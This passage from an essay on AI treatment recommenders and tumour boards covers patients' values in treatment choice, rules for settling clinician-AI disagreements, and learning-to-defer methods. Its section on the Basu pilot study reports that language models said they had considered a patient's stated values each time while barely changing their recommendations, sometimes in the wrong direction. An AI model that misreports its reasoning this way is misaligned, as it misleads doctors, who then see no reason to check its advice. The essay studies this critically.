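Nearly all the experiments tested clinicians working alone, but a tumour board makes its recommendations as a group. Discussion could help a board spot bad advice because members notice different things. In Mainz, where eight to 12 members attended, they rated the models' advice similarly for some patients and very differently for others. The researchers suggest that members from different specialties may see a case differently.

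How well a group of doctors screens recommendations depends on how many objections it takes to reject one. Suppose three doctors judge independently, and each objects to 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, the rates from the simulated ward. If one objection is enough, the group rejects 99.5% of the unsafe recommendations but also 64% of the safe ones. If it takes two, the group rejects 92% of the unsafe ones and only 20% of the safe ones, which is better than a single doctor on both counts.

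Real boards will gain less than this because their members' judgements are not independent. A junior member may keep quiet after the senior surgeon has spoken, and if someone reads out the recommendation at the start, the others may form their views around it.

In one of the two unsafe cases on the simulated ward, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. This persuaded doctors to change their dose only 5% of the time. That is reassuring about doctors' independence from nurses, but a senior surgeon who supported the recommender would probably be harder to resist. The same resistance would also be a problem if the colleague were right.

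An experiment with real boards could separate these effects. Members would write down their plans before the meeting, see correct or incorrect advice either individually or as a group, and then record a final decision. Researchers could count how often discussion led the board to keep a good plan that most members had been ready to abandon, and how often the others persuaded the only member who was right to change her mind.

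## Patients' values in treatment disagreements

Discussion can help a board catch a factual mistake, but some disagreements would remain even without one, because every treatment ranking depends on both how likely each outcome is and a value judgement about how much each outcome matters.

### Same facts, different rankings

Suppose treatment A gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving five years and a 30% risk of a lasting complication, such as numb hands. Treatment B gives her a 74% chance of survival and a 5% risk of the complication. (The figures are invented.) To compare them, let survival be worth 1 and avoiding the complication be worth w. Each treatment's score is its chance of survival minus w times its risk of the complication:

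- A scores 0.80 − 0.30w.
- B scores 0.74 − 0.05w.

B is better when 0.25w is more than 0.06, which means when w is above 0.24.

| Value of avoiding the complication (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.740 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.770 | 0.735 | A |
| 0.24 | 0.728 | 0.728 | Equal |
| 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.720 | B |

Among 100 patients, A would save six more lives than B and cause 25 more complications, or about four for each additional life saved. Someone who works with her hands might well give the complication a higher weight, w, than someone who doesn't. The form of the score also involves a choice. This one counts the complication equally whether or not the patient survives five years. If it counted the complication only in survivors, and they were as likely to have it as anyone else, B would score better only when w was above about 0.30.

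Ranking treatments by survival alone is still a value judgement, because it sets w at zero. Two advisers can therefore agree on all four percentages and still recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues describe a patient with a small lung clot who has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about bleeding. If that worry is why his doctor prefers monitoring, the doctor and the recommender may agree about every risk.

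The same problem arises in diagnosis. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to decision thresholds built into diagnostic systems, because patients differ in how much they mind a false alarm compared with a missed disease.

### McDougall's argument about Watson

In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) argued that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by a single value, length of life, and so risked a return to paternalism with a computer in the doctor's place. Watson applied that value to every patient, although one person with a terminal cancer may want more chemotherapy and another may want palliative care. Doctors and patients could not see from the ranked list that it contained a value judgement, so they might think the computer had simply worked out the right answer. McDougall thought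 the patient's wishes should determine the order of the list, so discussing them after the list appeared was not enough.

Her remedy is value-flexible design, in which a system can rank treatments by the individual patient's values. She contrasts this with value-sensitive design, an older approach that mostly builds in a community's shared values. In the example above, designers following the older approach might survey patients and set w to the average, whereas a value-flexible system would let each patient set w herself.

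McDougall's description of Watson may be too simple, since the system's ratings probably reflected the trade-offs of the New York specialists who trained it. But this strengthens her complaint, because a hospital in Bengaluru could not have looked up those trade-offs.

#### Di Nucci's replies

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees with McDougall, arguing that machine learning is well suited to taking account of patients' values, and better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. That may be true of future systems, but it doesn't defend Watson as it was, and a system that took account of patients' values would be what McDougall is asking for.

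He also points out that Watson only gives advice, while the doctor and patient make the decision. In a later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) accept that the distinction between advising and deciding is less clear. Watson supports the decision partly by producing its own prioritised list, and hospitals can give it anything from very little influence to full control. A busy doctor who always starts at the top of the list gives it considerable influence, even if she signs every prescription.

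His best reply is that doctors have always pressured patients by how they present the options, so anyone who objects to a machine doing it should have objected long ago. This is right, so a board's unstated values need the same scrutiny. But the scale differs. A patient who dislikes one board's priorities can ask for a second opinion at another hospital, but if both hospitals follow the same recommender, she may get the same value of w twice.

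Di Nucci ends with the opposite worry, that including the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and "not purely medical". This would be a problem if the system returned only a final ranking. It could instead show the probabilities first and then rank the treatments using the w the patient gave, so her doctor could check each part separately.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing Watson's effect on patients' autonomy empirically by measuring value-congruence, which is roughly whether people's choices match what they say matters to them. They borrow the measure from research on patient decision aids. For treatments A and B, a hospital could ask patients for their w and count how many of those whose w is well above 0.24 receive B, both with and without the recommender.

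### What boards hear about patients' wishes

Cancer boards seldom discuss what patients want. For *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*, Wihl, Rosell and colleagues (2021) observed 336 case discussions at a Swedish university hospital in 2019, held by three boards that dealt with brain tumours, sarcomas, and cancers of the liver and bile ducts. The boards recommended a treatment in 92% of the discussions, but somebody mentioned the patient's preferences in only 14 (4.2%). Members judged the patient as a person in 38 discussions, with remarks such as "Very nice gentleman" or "Much drama around the patient".

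The 4.2% figure does not mean the boards ignored patients' wishes in every other case. Some wishes may have been in the files without anyone reading them out, and in many cases one treatment may have been clearly better for almost anybody. Wihl and colleagues could not tell whether mentioning preferences changed the decisions.

McDougall objects that with Watson, the patient reacts to a ranking that others have already made. The same objection applies to a board if it treats its recommendation as only advice and leaves the patient's values to be discussed later at the clinic. Those discussions also don't always happen. Wihl and colleagues cite a study in which patients' values and preferences came up in only 22% of consultations about radiotherapy before rectal cancer surgery.

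The physician in charge of a patient is the person most likely to know what the patient wants, but may be absent from the board meeting. In *Patients’ Non-Medical Characteristics Contribute to Collective Medical Decision-Making*, a study of 290 cases at four boards, this physician was absent for 112 (39%).

Some hospitals have tried to change this. Mangel, Kövér and colleagues (2025), in *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion*, describe a Hungarian centre that added a second meeting of cancer specialists, partly to consider what patients preferred and could tolerate. *Active involvement of patients, radiation oncologists, and surgeons* describes a clinic for recurrent rectal cancer where the patient meets the whole team, though the doctors try to reach a consensus before she joins them.

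### Asking patients what matters to them

Researchers have long had methods for measuring something like w. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe several in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, including the standard gamble. The patient chooses between living with the complication for certain and a gamble that gives her normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference. If that happens at 0.9, she values life with the complication about a tenth less than a healthy life, so w is about 0.1 and treatment A suits her. If it happens at 0.6, w is about 0.4 and B suits her. Yu and colleagues warn that the method takes time and that the answers can depend on how the interviewer frames the question.

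Two methods from October 2026 build such answers into the software. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) is for treatment in several stages and updates the patient's preferences from a questionnaire at each stage. It converts her answers into a number between 0 and 1, written Φ(H), and weighs efficacy against toxicity in the ratio Φ(H) to 1 − Φ(H). If survival measures efficacy and the complication measures toxicity, the threshold of 0.24 corresponds to a Φ(H) of about 0.81, and patients above that would get treatment A.

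*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) notes that when a treatment affects several outcomes, measuring its overall benefit requires weighing them by someone's preferences. The method therefore aims to learn that benefit rather than all of the person's preferences, which should take fewer questions. To choose between A and B, an oncologist needs to know only whether w, the weight of numb hands relative to five-year survival, is above 0.24. She could ask the patient whether six more chances in 100 of being alive in five years are worth 25 more chances in 100 of numb hands. Software would be more useful with six treatments and several side effects, which few people could compare in their heads.

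#### Whether language models respond to the answers

A language model needs no special design to accept a patient's preferences, because the doctor can type them in. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much this changes a model's recommendations. Four models received an oncology case and a cardiology case, each presented either without preferences or with one of 12 preference statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

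When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. So a hospital that chooses a model may also be choosing a default w, probably without knowing it. All four models reported taking the patient's values into account every time she stated any, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. When her statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction, but Gemini's did so only 62.5% of the time.

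Basu treats the small shifts as a form of misalignment, but a small shift is not always a mistake. For example, a patient should get treatment B whether w is 0.3 or 0.9. The failures to shift in the expected direction are more worrying, because a doctor who reads that the model has considered her patient's values has no reason to check. The study is a small pilot, with one run per condition and ratings that no clinician verified. One simple remedy, making GPT-5.2 score each option against several criteria, only raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five.

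Basu's figures could be used in a proposed label, "Values In the Model", that would disclose a system's default values. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* proposes that developers test each system on a library of cases in which the decision depends on values. The label might then show that the system's choices resemble insurers' more than patients'. It would warn the oncologist about the default w, but she would still have to ask the patient for the patient's own.

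#### Predicting preferences

Other researchers want machines to predict what a patient would choose, mainly for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. A relative usually has to judge what such a patient would have wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea by arguing that relatives often guess wrong and find the task very stressful. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to use surveys to predict preferences from characteristics such as age, education and religion. A newer proposal, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, would train a language model on the patient's own digital records.

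Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read it themselves, and that if they don't, the model can only make a plausible guess from what similar people want. This objection is good when the evidence is a clear statement, such as an email about never wanting to live on a ventilator, but weaker when the evidence is hundreds of small hints that no relative has time to read. A model might combine those hints usefully, but somebody would have to test its predictions on people who can still say whether the predictions are right.

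The 66-year-old woman can speak for herself, so her oncologist doesn't need a prediction. A predicted w could help start the conversation, but using it without asking her would be the paternalism that McDougall feared, even if the statistics behind it were good.

### What this means for deference

The case for deferring to a more reliable judge applies to probabilities but not to w. Neither a board's years of training nor a recommender's training on a million records would make its w more correct than the woman's.

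Doctors know things that should influence her answer. An oncologist who has treated hundreds of people with numb hands can tell her how many went back to work and how many got used to it. People who live with the complication can tell her more. She may reasonably defer to them on these facts before deciding how much the numbness matters to her. She may also ask the oncologist to choose for her, but then the oncologist should explain which trade-off that choice makes.

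Patients' values also complicate the evidence from track records. Suppose a randomised trial compares a recommender that always chooses A with a board that always chooses B. Five-year survival will be six percentage points higher with the recommender, but it will still be the worse adviser for every patient whose w is above 0.24. The trial would have to report complications as well as survival, and each patient would have to weigh the two results.

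### When the patient sides with the recommender

Suppose the woman has seen both recommendations and wants chemotherapy, as the recommender proposed, but her oncologist agrees with the board that she should take only the tablets. Respect for her values now seems to favour following the recommender.

The oncologist's response should depend on why the woman wants chemotherapy. In the earlier invented figures, chemotherapy would lower her risk of relapse from 15% to 12%. If she knows this and thinks the reduction is worth months of side effects, that judgement is hers to make. If the board considered chemotherapy medically acceptable but not worthwhile, its objection is also a value judgement, and hers should prevail even though a computer gave her the idea.

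The patient may instead want chemotherapy because she believes the computer is more accurate than her doctors. She has no special authority on that factual question. The oncologist should tell her what is known about the accuracy of each, though for most recommenders that is not much. If the recommender has the better record in disagreements like this one, the oncologist should say so.

Some patients may assume that a treatment decision has only one right answer and that the machine has found it. In the L.A. Times, the physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure for a heart rhythm problem. The patient cared most about avoiding a long recovery and being able to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better.

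That was a fairly easy case, because the patient's goals supported the less invasive option. A doctor could use questions about values to talk a patient out of disagreeing with the board. One safeguard is to ask the same questions of patients who accept the board's plan, since some of them would prefer the recommender's plan.

It is unclear how often patients will side with a machine against their doctors. One patient interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* summed up his view of AI making medical decisions as "together with the doctor, yes—on its own, no". But the interviews were about patients' expectations, and none of these patients had to choose between a doctor and a machine.

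A patient's values do not entitle her to every treatment a recommender might propose. She can refuse chemotherapy for any reason, but she can't oblige a doctor to give her drugs that the doctor has good reason to think would do her more harm than good. If the recommender had no record of her heart failure, the board's objection is about the facts, and the oncologist may decline to give the treatment.

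Many cases will fall between these two, with a plan riskier than the board would like but not clearly harmful. *Ethical dilemmas surrounding patients´ “unwise” treatment preferences and suboptimal decision quality* describes three people with kidney cancer who chose treatment outside the guidelines and whose cancer later came back. In judging their decisions, whether they understood the risk when they chose matters more than the recurrences, because a person can knowingly accept a higher risk and be unlucky. If the woman understands the risk and her oncologist still has doubts about prescribing the chemotherapy, the oncologist can offer her a second opinion from doctors who have not seen either recommendation.

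## Rules for settling a disagreement

The 66-year-old woman's oncologist can take days to arrange a second opinion, but doctors have to settle some disagreements within hours. One such case is Pozzi and colleagues' hypothetical 75-year-old man with a small lung clot, who arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. Untreated lung clots kill up to 30% of patients, but clots as small as his may not always need treatment. Blood thinners could also make him bleed, and he has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before.

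Pozzi and colleagues discuss an imaginary case in which a recommender called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient, while his doctor, Dr Parker, recommends close monitoring without drugs. Her colleagues have used PE-TER for more than five years, and it performs about as well as they do. Pozzi and colleagues use the case to criticise three rules: deferring to the system, letting the clinician override it, and calling a second physician. They think Dr Parker should first find out why her recommendation differs from PE-TER's.

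### Deferring to PE-TER

If Dr Parker defers by default, the man gets the full dose unless she has a recognised reason to depart from the advice, such as one of Lange's conditions. This rule is quick to apply, which matters in an emergency.

Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often overstate how accurate medical AI is, and that the rule undervalues what doctors learn from experience and listening to patients. Dr Parker would also be accountable to the man for a decision whose reasons she cannot reconstruct.

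A simpler objection is that if PE-TER performs only about as well as clinicians, and Dr Parker is a typical one, each should be right about equally often when they disagree, so PE-TER's record gives her no reason to prefer its verdict. But the case is then a weak test of deference, because Bjerring and Busch's obligation to defer applies only to systems that outperform the clinician. If PE-TER had been right in 80% of its past disagreements with Dr Parker about patients who had bled before, her unease would be a poor reason to withhold the drug.

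Pozzi and colleagues also suppose that PE-TER compares the man with stable and otherwise healthy patients, who did best on a full dose. He has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so a full dose may be wrong for him. Dr Parker could discover the mismatch only if she knew which patients PE-TER had compared him with, and a doctor who defers by default has little reason to ask.

### Letting Dr Parker override

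Laws and professional guidelines often require that a clinician be able to override a system. Under this rule Dr Parker decides, and the man gets monitoring unless she changes her mind. The rule makes it clear who is responsible, and patients may accept AI more readily if a doctor makes the final decision.

But the rule does not specify when the doctor should override. Pozzi and colleagues quote an international guideline under which humans should overrule predictions "when necessary", which leaves each user to decide when that is. They also object that such rules seem to leave no room for a compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners. This objection is unconvincing, because a doctor who can reject PE-TER's advice can also accept part of it.

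The greater danger is that the clinician will override good advice. Pozzi and colleagues' example is the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where a person overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They went outside medicine because they found few documented cases of doctors harming patients by overriding a correct system. That is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because if the patient goes without blood thinners and dies of another clot, nobody can be sure that the drug would have saved him.

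People seem inclined to trust themselves too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to AI predictions, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Checking facts online is very different from treating patients, but the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also rejected most of the correct advice. Those who chose between red and blue treatments, however, switched readily.

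### Calling a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. If a system contradicts the physician's diagnosis, another physician must give an opinion. If the system agrees, nobody needs to do anything further. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment.

Kempt and Nagel argue that a physician cannot resolve a disagreement with a machine-learning system by exchanging reasons, as she could with another physician, because the system responds only to data. She has to take its output into account but cannot question it, so the burden of justifying the decision falls on her. They compare her position to that of a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think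 she may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

The comparison with the colleague supports a weaker conclusion than it is meant to. His opinion is as good evidence after the accident as it was before, and if he was right in nine of his last ten disagreements with the clinician, she would be reckless to ignore it. She would still want another doctor to look at the case, because she doesn't know what he saw.

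Physicians seem to prefer seeking a third opinion when a physician and an AI system disagree. *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* surveyed about 160 physicians on how to handle such disagreements. If the two were equally accurate, 53% would ask for a third opinion and 44% would favour the physician. If the AI were more accurate, 68% would ask for a third opinion, 18% would favour the physician and 11% would favour the AI.

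Pozzi and colleagues worry that consulting a second physician would dangerously delay treatment for the man with the clot. Whether it would depends on the hospital and the hour, since a phone call to a colleague may take five minutes. Their other worry, that the colleague might suggest a third treatment such as a clot-dissolving drug, is more serious, because Dr Parker would then have three plans to choose from. The rule requires her to get an opinion but leaves the final decision to her.

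The colleague's opinion is also less useful if he shares her training and habits. In the earlier invented example, the recommender was right in 61% of its disagreements with the board when their errors were independent and in 78% when they overlapped. A second physician who settled the disagreements would have to be right more often than that to do better than following the recommender. For diagnosis at least, independent errors seem to help. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes.

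Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive, and they would not apply it where no doctor is available. Elsewhere, the extra work it creates depends on how often the clinician and the AI disagree. Manipal's original decisions fell outside Watson's green and amber options for 27% of patients, so the rule would have required another opinion for those patients.

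#### When the physician and the system agree

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too. Two judges can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A physician who treats the system's output as confirmation should be able to explain why it counts as confirmation. They argue that if the rule requires a second physician for disagreements, it should also require one for agreements. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without AI, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

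The objection is more serious if errors overlap. In the invented example, the rule would miss 15 of the board's 150 mistakes if errors were independent, but 80 if they overlapped.

Jongsma and Sand go too far in treating agreement and disagreement alike. The board is wrong in 61% or 78% of the disagreements but in 2% or 9% of the agreements. Second opinions are scarce, so most should go to the disagreements. A hospital can check a sample of the agreements.

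### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues want Dr Parker to find out whether her judgment differs from PE-TER's recommendation because of the evidence used, the weight given to that evidence, or the value placed on the outcomes.

Differences in evidence are usually the easiest to fix. PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker can see that the man is stable and hear what worries him. If PE-TER lacked his history of bleeding, she can enter it and request a new recommendation. She can also collect more evidence, such as an ultrasound scan of his legs, which might show further clots and strengthen the case for treatment.

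Sometimes a check shows that the clinician and the system did not really disagree. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* sorted 1,265 recorded differences between physicians and CSCO AI, a Chinese system for breast cancer treatment. In 277 (22%), the physicians had misjudged whether their decision matched the system's. In another 126 (10%), they had missed or misread important information about the disease. The study attributed the other 862 (68%) to differences in treatment strategy, a very broad category. Comparing the two plans and rereading the file might therefore have explained about a third of the differences, but the rest would have needed more work.

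Suppose Dr Parker and PE-TER have the same facts and agree on the risks over the next three months (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Another dangerous clot | Serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 1% | 8% |
| Short course | 2% | 4% |
| Monitoring | 4% | 2% |

The best plan depends on how bad the man considers a clot compared with a bleed. If he considers a clot less bad, monitoring is best. If he considers it between one and four times as bad, the short course is best, and if he considers it worse than that, the full dose is best. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both original plans are cautious, because one guards against clots and the other against bleeding. Dr Parker therefore cannot use caution to choose between them and needs to ask the man which he fears more, and by how much.

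The patient can't help settle a dispute about the evidence, such as how far his kidney disease raises the 8% risk of bleeding. The doctor needs trial results or a specialist for that. It helps to separate this question from how much the patient fears bleeding, because a doctor who describes her own fear as a reading of the evidence may never ask about his.

Pozzi and colleagues favor the short course because it takes account of both PE-TER's advice and Dr Parker's knowledge of the patient. Given the risks in the table, it is a good choice for many people. But if its risks were 3.5% for a clot and 6% for bleeding, it would not be the best plan for anyone, whatever their values. Dr Parker should choose it only if its risks suit the patient, and the fact that it falls between the two recommendations is no reason to think they do.

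A stated justification could make differences in values easier to spot. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who hopes to attend her granddaughter's birth in six months. A system advises against chemotherapy, and a language model then suggests a plausible justification, that the treatment would extend her life by only six months and make those months less comfortable. Her doctor checks this against the medical facts, and Alice replies that she would accept the discomfort to be at the birth. The proposal is untested. The justification gives Alice something specific to object to, but the language model supplies it to fit the advice, and it may not be what produced that advice. Alice and her doctor could therefore end up discussing a value judgement that played no part in the first system's advice.

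In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement. If the disagreement came from an entry missing from the patient's record and disappeared when Dr Parker corrected the record, the patient gains little from hearing about it. If it comes from a value judgement or real uncertainty about the risks, he needs to know, because it bears on his choice.

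### Whether a standard procedure would help

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every disagreement. They argue that the sources of disagreement are too varied, and that both parties may be wrong, or right for different reasons.

Always following PE-TER would harm some patients, and so would always following Dr Parker. This is a good argument against a protocol that fixes the answer, but a protocol can instead set the steps for reaching one. Looking for the source of the disagreement would be a sensible first step.

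Without required steps, little stops Dr Parker from overriding any recommendation she dislikes. She can always say that only she has met the patient, or that PE-TER gives too little weight to bleeding. Both are usually partly true, so neither shows that she is right this time. Looking for the source of the disagreement may even make overriding easier by giving her respectable explanations.

A minimal procedure would require Dr Parker to write down the fact, risk estimate or preference that decided her choice, and what would have changed her mind. A colleague would later check a sample of these notes, so each would have to give a checkable reason, such as "He has bled from the gut, and PE-TER has no input for that", rather than just "clinical judgement". This proposal is untested, but it would take about a minute and would also be useful in an emergency, when a doctor has no time to work out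 her own procedure.

The note might protect her too. Berz explains that in English law, a doctor who departs from an established protocol needs an explanation to avoid an inference of negligence. PE-TER's advice is not such a protocol, but a court would presumably still find a reason she wrote down at the time more persuasive than one she remembered two years later.

In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose building some of this into the software, which might prompt physicians to justify their judgement, show them recent research and guidelines, or warn them that data about the patient are missing. These designs are also untested. Starke and colleagues would have doctors treat a disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. That suits the man with the clot, because guidelines leave his treatment open, but it would be wrong if somebody had misread his scan.

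### What a tumour board can do with more time

Suppose the same man has a small kidney tumour instead of a lung clot. A tumour board recommends monitoring it because of his age and poor kidney function, while a recommender proposes surgery. The board can usually take another week to decide, so the delay that worried Pozzi and colleagues matters much less.

In 2021, Kempt and Nagel considered using AI to check the recommendations of a group of specialists, but doubted that such groups would have these systems in the foreseeable future. Manipal's board had already tried Watson by then. In real meetings, the Manipal and Mainz boards both decided on a plan before they saw a recommender's output, and then considered whether to change it. Neither the Manipal study nor the Mainz study compared this procedure with another or showed that patients did better.

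#### Before or after the board commits itself

A board that sees the system's recommendation of surgery before discussing the patient may never form its own view. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians treating sepsis often became more confident when AI information matched a plan they already had. Less often, clinicians who did not yet have a plan adopted the system's. Agarwal and colleagues' participants put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. These findings are another reason for the board to decide before seeing the recommendation.

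The drawback is that people defend decisions they have announced. Manipal's board changed some of its plans, but it may have kept others that it should have changed. It might help if each member privately wrote down a plan before the discussion. A surgeon who had favoured an operation all along could then say so without seeming to defer to the machine.

A recommender may also have information that the board needs from the start, such as a blood result that nobody mentioned or a trial published last month. The board could see these facts first, and the recommendation only after members had written down their plans. This arrangement is also untested, and it would fail if the list of facts gave the recommendation away, as a list containing only trials of kidney surgery would.

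#### Recording the reasons

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives a diagnostic example in which an endocrinologist judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To override the tool, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool is right, her decision also exposes the patient to harm.

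A tumour board that has to write a reason only when it departs from the recommender has an incentive to agree with it, especially at the end of a list of 40 patients. It would be fairer to require a reason for every disagreement, whichever plan the board finally chooses. For example, if the board first prefers another treatment for a man with a kidney tumour but then accepts the recommender's plan for surgery, it should record why it changed its mind.

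The Mainz board had the opposite bias, because it could change a plan only if the advice exposed an oversight or misjudgement. This rule kept the board from deferring without a reason, but it also kept the board from benefiting from a recommender's better record when the advice didn't reveal a particular mistake.

#### Re-reviewing a sample of cases

The ADBoard researchers in Berlin planned to send disagreements to a separate meeting of experts, and the Manipal board reviewed its disagreements with Watson a second time. Neither procedure covers cases where the board and the recommender agreed, so neither can catch false confirmation, where both are wrong.

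A hospital could instead pick 30 disagreements and 30 agreements at random every three months and send them to a board at another hospital. The reviewers would see the information that was available at the time, but not the clinician's plan, the recommender's plan, or whether the two had disagreed. At two minutes per patient, the usual pace in Britain, the review would take two hours.

Suppose the reviewers prefer the original board's plan in 12 of the 30 disagreements. The true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 58%, so the board would have learned little. If the same pattern continued for a year, they would prefer the board's plan in 48 of 120 disagreements, with a plausible range of 32% to 49%. It would then be fairly clear that the reviewers prefer the recommender's plans more often, and the board would have a rough estimate of its own record in disagreements.

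The agreements are harder to interpret. If the reviewers reject 10% of the shared plans, some of the rejected plans will be mistakes and others will reflect ordinary differences between competent boards. A second outside board would help to separate the two if it reviewed the rejected plans mixed with others, without knowing which had been rejected. If both outside boards rejected a plan, that would be a good reason to reopen the case. But outside reviewers can share the original board's habits, and their opinions can't replace data on patients' outcomes.

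### Signs that the clinicians should reconsider

The clearest sign is a fact that the clinicians missed or misread. If the man's kidney function has improved since the board last saw a blood test, the board's main reason for monitoring may no longer apply, and it should discuss him again even if nobody trusts the recommender. Experience protects only modestly against such mistakes. In the CSCO AI study, missed or misread information accounted for 9% of senior physicians' disagreements with the system and 10% of junior physicians'.

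A newer trial or guideline is also a good reason if it covers patients like this one. A trial that showed a benefit from surgery in 60-year-olds with healthy kidneys would be weak evidence for operating on him. Members should read the trial before changing the plan, since a recommender may cite it wrongly.

The board should also reconsider if it has a poor record in similar disagreements. This is probably the hardest sign to act on, because members may review the man's case again and find nothing wrong with their reasoning. But if outside reviewers had preferred surgery in 28 of the last 40 disagreements about small kidney tumours, the members probably found nothing wrong with their reasoning in most of those 28 either. They should at least ask a kidney surgeon from another hospital to judge the case without seeing either plan, and take her opinion seriously if she chooses surgery.

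Other signs come from the discussion. Members may all favour monitoring but give reasons that contradict one another, or they may think of their main reason only after seeing the recommendation. The plan may also depend on a patient preference that nobody has checked. If the board recommended monitoring because "he wouldn't want an operation at his age", someone should ask the patient.

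## When the recommender should hand over a case or be corrected

The recommender should sometimes hand a case over to clinicians. For example, if its makers tested it on very few people like the man with the kidney tumour, his doctors might do better without its proposal. Under selective deferral, a system decides some cases and passes the others to clinicians.

### The rule for handing over

For each patient, the rule needs three numbers:

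- **m**, the probability that the system's own proposal is right
- **h**, the probability that the clinicians would be right if they decided the case
- **c**, the cost of the clinicians' time, in the same units

A hospital that sets c at 0.02 would accept up to two more wrong decisions per 100 patients to avoid 100 discussions. Letting the system decide has an expected cost of 1 − m, and handing over costs 1 − h + c. The system should therefore hand over when

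h − c ≥ m

Mozannar and Sontag prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that this rule, without the cost term, gives the fewest errors overall. They note that the cost is easy to add. The table applies the rule to three invented patients, with c = 0.02.

| Patient | m | h | h − c | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, common breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | The system |
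| Breast cancer and heart failure | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.83 | The clinicians |
| Very rare tumour | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | The system |

The clinicians would do slightly better for the first patient, but not by enough to justify their time. She might disagree, since using c means weighing her risk against the time clinicians could spend on other patients.

For the third patient, the system keeps the case even though it is wrong nearly half the time, because the clinicians would do worse. That is correct if the system and the clinicians are the only choices. A sensible hospital would add another option, such as a specialist centre, with its own h and c.

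Older methods, known as rejection learning, hand over a case whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of how reliable the clinician is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this makes sense only if clinicians are equally reliable for every patient. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should not hand over those cases. Their alternative, learning to defer, takes the clinician's reliability into account. This also matters for fairness, because if a board gives older women too little chemotherapy, a less biased system should hand over fewer of their cases. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent.

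To train such a system, developers need the facts of each past case, the clinicians' decision and the right answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "hand over" to the model's possible outputs, and training rewards that output only where the clinician was right. They train the model and the hand-over rule together, which can change what the model learns. Suppose clinicians are almost always right about common cancers but struggle with a small group of unusual ones. A simple model trained alone would be fitted to both groups and might fit neither. If it can hand over cases, it can leave the common cancers to the clinicians and specialise in the unusual ones. Hospitals usually want the machine to take the routine cases instead, but under this rule only the cost of clinicians' time would justify that.

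### Results from screening

The best-known results come from diagnosis. CoDoC, which Google researchers and their partners presented in 2023, learns when to rely on an existing AI system and when to rely on clinicians, using the AI system's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so these figures do not show how clinicians would behave if a machine chose their cases.

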